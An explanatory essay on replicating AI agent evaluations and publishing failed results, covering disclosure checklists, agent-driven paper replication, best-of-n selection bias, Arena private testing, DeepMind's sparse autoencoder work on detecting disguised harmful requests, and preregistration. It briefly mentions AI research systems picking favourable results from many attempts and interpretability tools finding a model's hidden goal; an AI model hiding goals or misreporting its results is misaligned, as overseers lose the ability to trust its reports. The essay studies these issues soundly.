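| Agent | The model versions, scaffold, instructions, tools and limits |
| Environment | A digest of the software in which the agents worked |
| Runs | Dates, temperature, number of attempts and how the laboratory combined them |
| Results | Scores with intervals, counts of each type of failure, and unfinished runs |
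| Grading | How often people checked the grader and how often they disagreed with it |
| Cost | Tokens, time and money |
| Training | Number of trained agents, seeds, data and the effort spent tuning each method |
| Interests | Who paid for the work and who gains from a good result |

The entry on training is an addition, because neither list was designed to cover claims about a training method. Recording most of the other technical details needn't take much work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide small additions to two open-source agent programs so that they write the settings to a file after every run.

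Full disclosure doesn't make a result correct, because a laboratory could perfectly describe a badly chosen test. But the description would let others see that the test was badly chosen.

Laboratories also have good reasons to withhold some material. ISED advises evaluators not to publish instructions for attacking a model or dangerous knowledge about weapons, although they can share some of this with governments or the model's developer. It also recommends keeping part of every test set private, in case developers train on the published tasks or on imitations of them. The share to keep private is an open question, but it may have to be large.

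Secret tasks are a problem for replication because outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair. A joint study can solve much of this by letting another participating laboratory inspect the tasks after the runs, under an agreement not to publish them.

### Can AI agents make replication cheap?

Much of the work of replication requires skill. Someone has to read the paper, fill in missing details, write the code and find out why it fails. Agents can now do some of this, but two recent studies give very different impressions of how well they do it.

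In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce important results from 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. Experts had already completed every task in the same environment, so an impossible task could not explain an agent's failure. The agents received the paper, a task description and the scientific software, but not the experts' solution. Evaluators then deleted each agent's outputs, reran its work without internet access and scored only the newly generated evidence.

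The best setup, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, earned an average of 59.08% of the available credit. It scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 papers (13.98%). Seventy-one papers were not fully reproduced by any agent. Across all ten setups, agents were better at building models and running simulations (averaging about 62% on each) than at showing that the results supported the paper's claim (43%). An AI model, GPT-5.6-sol, graded the parts that needed scientific judgement, including those in its own work.

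In Hans and Bilionis (2026), *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, the results look much better. Agents worked from four papers without using the original code, and all three separate runs on each paper finished. The runs matched 158 targets in total, such as an error rate, an equation or the shape of a curve.

This is not a 100% success rate in the same sense, because each agent chose its own targets and decided how close a result had to be. A run counted as finished only when every target on its list had a match, and runs on the same paper had different numbers of targets and different rules for accepting a match. The agents did have to record each rule before judging the result, and automatic checks rejected direct copies of the paper's figures. The four papers describe well-known methods with public code, so the models may also have learned relevant code in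 training.

The difference between the studies suggests that people should set the targets and acceptance rules before an agent starts. The rules also affect how much an agent's verdict should change our confidence in a result. Suppose a published success has a 40% chance of being true, and an agent confirms 14% of true results but wrongly confirms 1% of false ones. If the agent succeeds, the chance that the result is true rises to about 90%. If it fails, the chance falls only to about 37%, because the agent would probably have failed even if the result were true. With looser rules that let it confirm 5% of false results, a success would raise the chance to only about 65%.

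An agent's successful replication can therefore be strong evidence if the checks are strict, but a failed one is mainly a reason to ask a person to investigate. Running several agents helps less if they all use the same model, since they may misunderstand the paper in the same way.

Quick replication attempts by agents could still change which results get checked. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of about six hours on each *PaperBenchX* task, so a journal or a group of laboratories could have agents try to replicate many papers and send the unclear cases to experts. Agents could also rerun published code and recalculate scores from stored transcripts, which is easier than rebuilding a method from its description.

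Claims about training large agents will remain expensive to check because most of the cost is computing power. An AI agent might write a second implementation of the invented laboratory's method, but the four laboratories would still have to pay to train up to 88 agents with the new and old methods.

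## Why publish results that failed?

Suppose the four laboratories train all 88 agents and find that the new method makes no difference. Other developers would benefit from knowing this, but the laboratories have little reason to write it up, because such a result attracts few customers or readers. If they don't publish it, the next laboratory to have the same idea may pay for the same experiment.

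Leaving failed results unpublished also makes the published ones misleading. Imagine that 100 laboratories try a method that has no effect, each comparing one run of a new agent with one run of an old one. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about eight laboratories will see a gain of at least three points by luck. The other 92 will see an average loss of about 0.3 points. If only the eight publish, their papers will show an average gain of about four points and look like independent replications of each other, even if every number in them is correct and nobody cheated.

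### The best of ten

The same thing can happen inside one laboratory. Say it trains ten variants of its new method, all of which truly solve 31% of the tasks. It tests each variant once and reports only the best score. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the best of n equally good variants will beat their true success rate by an average of

expected advantage = c_n × σ

where c_n is the average size of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws, c_n is about 1.54, so the advantage is 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points. The laboratory would report about 33.3% for a method that is no better than the old one.

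| Variants tested | c_n | Average advantage from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 points |

The old agent's score also varies. The best of ten useless variants has about a 34% chance of beating a single run of the old agent by three points or more, compared with 8% for one variant.

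Choosing the best variant is still sensible, because real variants usually differ. If their true success rates also had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner would lead the average by about 3.3 points, and half of that lead would be real. The mistake is to report the score that the laboratory used to choose the winner. Testing the winner again and reporting only the new score would remove this bias.

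### Private testing on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives model i a probability of π_i/(π_i + π_j) of beating model j, where π is a model's strength. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

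Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that some developers could test several unreleased models privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, when it was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

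To see how much a developer could gain by publishing only the higher of two scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, but a developer who picks the best of several scores exploits this noise. The intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard deviation of about 11, so with the same number of votes, the best of 27 equally good models would score roughly 21 points above their average by chance.

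Arena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. The simulated advantage depends on how much the variants' scores differ, and the researchers chose that number themselves. The paper also reports conflicting results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That is a small difference in quality, but it could still move a model up the rankings when scores are close.

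Private testing can also supply training data. The researchers raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three variants instead of one. In a separate experiment, they trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The version with the most Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, against 23.5% for the version with none, but it did slightly worse on a general knowledge test. Arena notes that the related test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to its live rankings.

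The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can test as many variants as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues found that only some developers seemed to know this. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

Arena has since changed part of its policy. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 the site began to mark the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after release. This warns readers about the temporary advantage, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently, including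 those of private variants. Arena does apply a similar rule to models that are already public. It won't stop a test of such a model once it has begun, and it always releases the score.

Meta also submitted to Arena a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". A complete list of scores would fix this only if it also showed which model produced each one.

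### Four kinds of failed result

People use "negative result" for findings that support very different conclusions. The examples below are invented.

| Result | Example | What it shows | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-powered null result | 44 agents per method; gain of 0.2 points, interval −1.9 to 2.3 | A gain of three points is unlikely | The smallest gain that would matter, the interval, and evidence that the test could have detected a gain |
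| Inconclusive small study | Three agents per method; gain of 0.2 points, interval −11 to 12 | Almost nothing on its own | Every agent's score, so that others can combine the data |
| Failed replication | The original gain was 3 ± 4.4 points; a second laboratory finds 0 ± 4.4 | The gain may be smaller than first reported | What the teams shared, what differed, and the uncertainty in the difference between their results |
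| Broken experiment | The harness loaded the old agent both times | Nothing about the method | The fault, how the team found it, which results it affected, and a corrected run |

Both the large study and the small one found "no significant difference", so readers learn little from that phrase without an interval. In the replication example, the two results differ by 3 ± 6.2 points, so they are compatible, and the second laboratory shouldn't claim to have refuted the first.

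A broken experiment can easily look like a null result. For example, a harness that mistakenly loads the same agent twice will find almost no difference. Researchers can guard against this by including a comparison with a known answer. If the harness can't detect the gap between two agents known to be ten points apart, its failure to find a smaller gain is only weak evidence that the gain doesn't exist.

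### What Google DeepMind learned from a failure

Researchers who study the inside of language models have put great effort into sparse autoencoders. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, x, and a sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild that list from a few entries in a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Researchers hope that each direction d corresponds to a concept, such as legal language. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately while keeping most of the z values at zero. Nobody has a list of the model's true concepts, so accurate rebuilding doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found them.

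In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tried the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including some disguised with tricks that the detector had not seen in training. They expected a detector built on a few meaningful concepts to handle new tricks better than one that used every number in x. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds the results.

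The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used one dictionary entry couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the numbers the autoencoders rebuilt also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoders had lost useful information.

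The team also reported what had worked. The autoencoders helped the team notice that harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, which a detector could have used as a shortcut. Cleaning the data may have helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

The team's result came from one task, and the team said it would not have been enough on its own to change direction. But other groups had also found disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at a major machine learning conference in 2025, found that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets but didn't consistently improve on them. Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. They published the work as informal notes because they didn't consider it a good fit for a paper.

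The notes were still useful. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had made slow progress in 2024 because it had measured how well autoencoders rebuilt the numbers inside a model instead of what people could do with the autoencoders. The team now recommends trying simple methods first and testing ideas on practical tasks. It still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things researchers didn't know to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. It also released a new set, described in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

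In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause. They created artificial data from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variation in the data. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests (for example, 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily people could interpret the entries). High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful concepts.

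*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes can also fail on new kinds of data, and that researchers should improve sparse methods instead of abandoning them. The failure published in the earlier conference study gave later researchers a harder test for their improvements. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new design on that study's 113 datasets. The design beat existing autoencoders on another set of tests, but only marginally on these.

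### Preregistration in practice

Preregistration means putting a study's hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis in a public registry before collecting the data. Nakayashiki (2026) preregistered only some of the experiments in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, which makes the value of preregistration easier to see.

The experiments tested agents that inherit notes from earlier work. Each agent received six short notes and could check the records behind two of them before deciding. One note warned against reusing a discount, but a later record had withdrawn the warning. In the first run, the agents followed the outdated note in 116 of 150 attempts. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to fetch the right record, the agents' decisions agreed with the current record in 145 of 150 attempts, up from 34.

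Nakayashiki fixed and timestamped the plan for the first three runs before they began but deposited it publicly only afterwards. The paper states that this was "not a preregistration". The distinction matters because a researcher could timestamp five plans and later reveal only the one that suited the results. If the researcher has to deposit plans publicly in advance, other people can see the unsuccessful ones too.

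For five later experiments, Nakayashiki deposited each plan before the first confirmatory call, meaning the first model request whose answer would count. One plan required a gain of at least 50 points, with the lower end of the interval above 38. The gain was 80.7 points, with an interval from 74.0 to 86.7.

Another experiment tested whether showing agents the date of the latest record would lead them to check the right note. The plan treated effects within ten points of zero as negligible. Agents shown the date checked the right note 4.0 points less often, with an interval from −11.3 to 3.3. Because the lower end was just below −10, Nakayashiki called the result inconclusive. Without a limit set in advance, it would have been easy to report that the dates had no effect.

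Nakayashiki also found that one of the original scenarios mistakenly gave an agent an unrealistically short deadline. The paper reports both the original gain of 61.3 points and the gain of 73.3 points from a corrected run, without averaging them. Sahu and Pandey were similarly open when they withdrew two of their claims.

Preregistration has limits here too. Nakayashiki designed the later experiments after seeing the first results and carried out every replication. The scenarios were small and scripted, so even carefully preregistered experiments can't show how often real agents inherit outdated notes. A registry also does little good unless someone compares the finished paper with the registered plan.

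### Where can failed results go?

Registered reports go further than preregistration because a journal reviews the plan before the experiment and agrees to publish any result, provided that the researchers follow the plan. That agreement removes much of the incentive to find a gain, and reviewers can fix a weak design before anyone pays to run it. But the review may take months, and a developer could withdraw the model in the meantime. Registered reports are therefore best for questions that are expensive to test and will still matter next year, such as whether a training method works across several models.

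They are less practical for a laboratory that tries hundreds of small changes. Its software can instead log every run, with the date, settings, score and reason for stopping. Readers could then see that 34% was the best of ten. Logging is especially important when AI agents do the research. Ding and colleagues list picking results from many attempts as one reason to distrust such a system's claims, and they examined whether each system disclosed how it chose its results. A log is complete only if researchers can't run experiments outside it.

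Some venues welcome results that others might reject as unexciting. Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a journal founded in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. It doesn't require a new method or a record score. The workshop series "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" has collected surprising failures since 2020, and since 2018 the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has invited people to repeat published work. A workshop paper is quick to write but may get less scrutiny and attention than the claim it contradicts.

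Large conferences have relied more on disclosure. The 2024 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, asked authors whether their project had used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed ones. The answer could alert reviewers to unreported experiments, but the checklist didn't require authors to publish the missing scores. A simple improvement would be to require authors to state, beside every headline score, how many variants they tested.

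### Objections to publishing failures

Most failed experiments don't need a full paper or peer review. A short entry in a searchable database would be enough for a routine result. Reviewers already have too many papers to read, and sending them every failure would make this worse. They could instead concentrate on failures that contradict an influential claim or could save other people a lot of money.

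Weak null results are a harder case. An experiment with three agents per method provides very little evidence, and readers may mistake a null result for proof that the method doesn't work. Yet combining 15 comparable studies of that size would give an interval of about ±2.1 points, similar to that of the large study with 88 agents, but only if the studies are published regardless of their results. If laboratories publish only the gains, the combined estimate will be precise but wrong. Small studies are therefore worth recording as data, with their intervals, even when they don't justify a conclusion.

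Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish failures. A list of failed ideas could save a competitor months of work and reveal what the company plans to build. Society benefits from the saved work, but the company that paid for the experiments doesn't, so appeals to openness will probably have little effect on their own. A company can keep most of its secrets if it publishes the number of variants it tested and their scores but doesn't describe them. It should have to publish at least this much if it advertises the best score, because customers can't interpret that score without knowing how many variants the company tested.

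Publishing some failures could help people cause harm. Attackers can learn what to try from a report that a safety filter misses a certain kind of request, and a detailed account of failed attempts to make a weapon could save someone from repeating them. The laboratory can withhold such details, as it would in a warning about a dangerous agent, and still publish the failure rate. Most failed training methods carry no such risk, so the possibility of misuse doesn't justify leaving failures out of the record in general.
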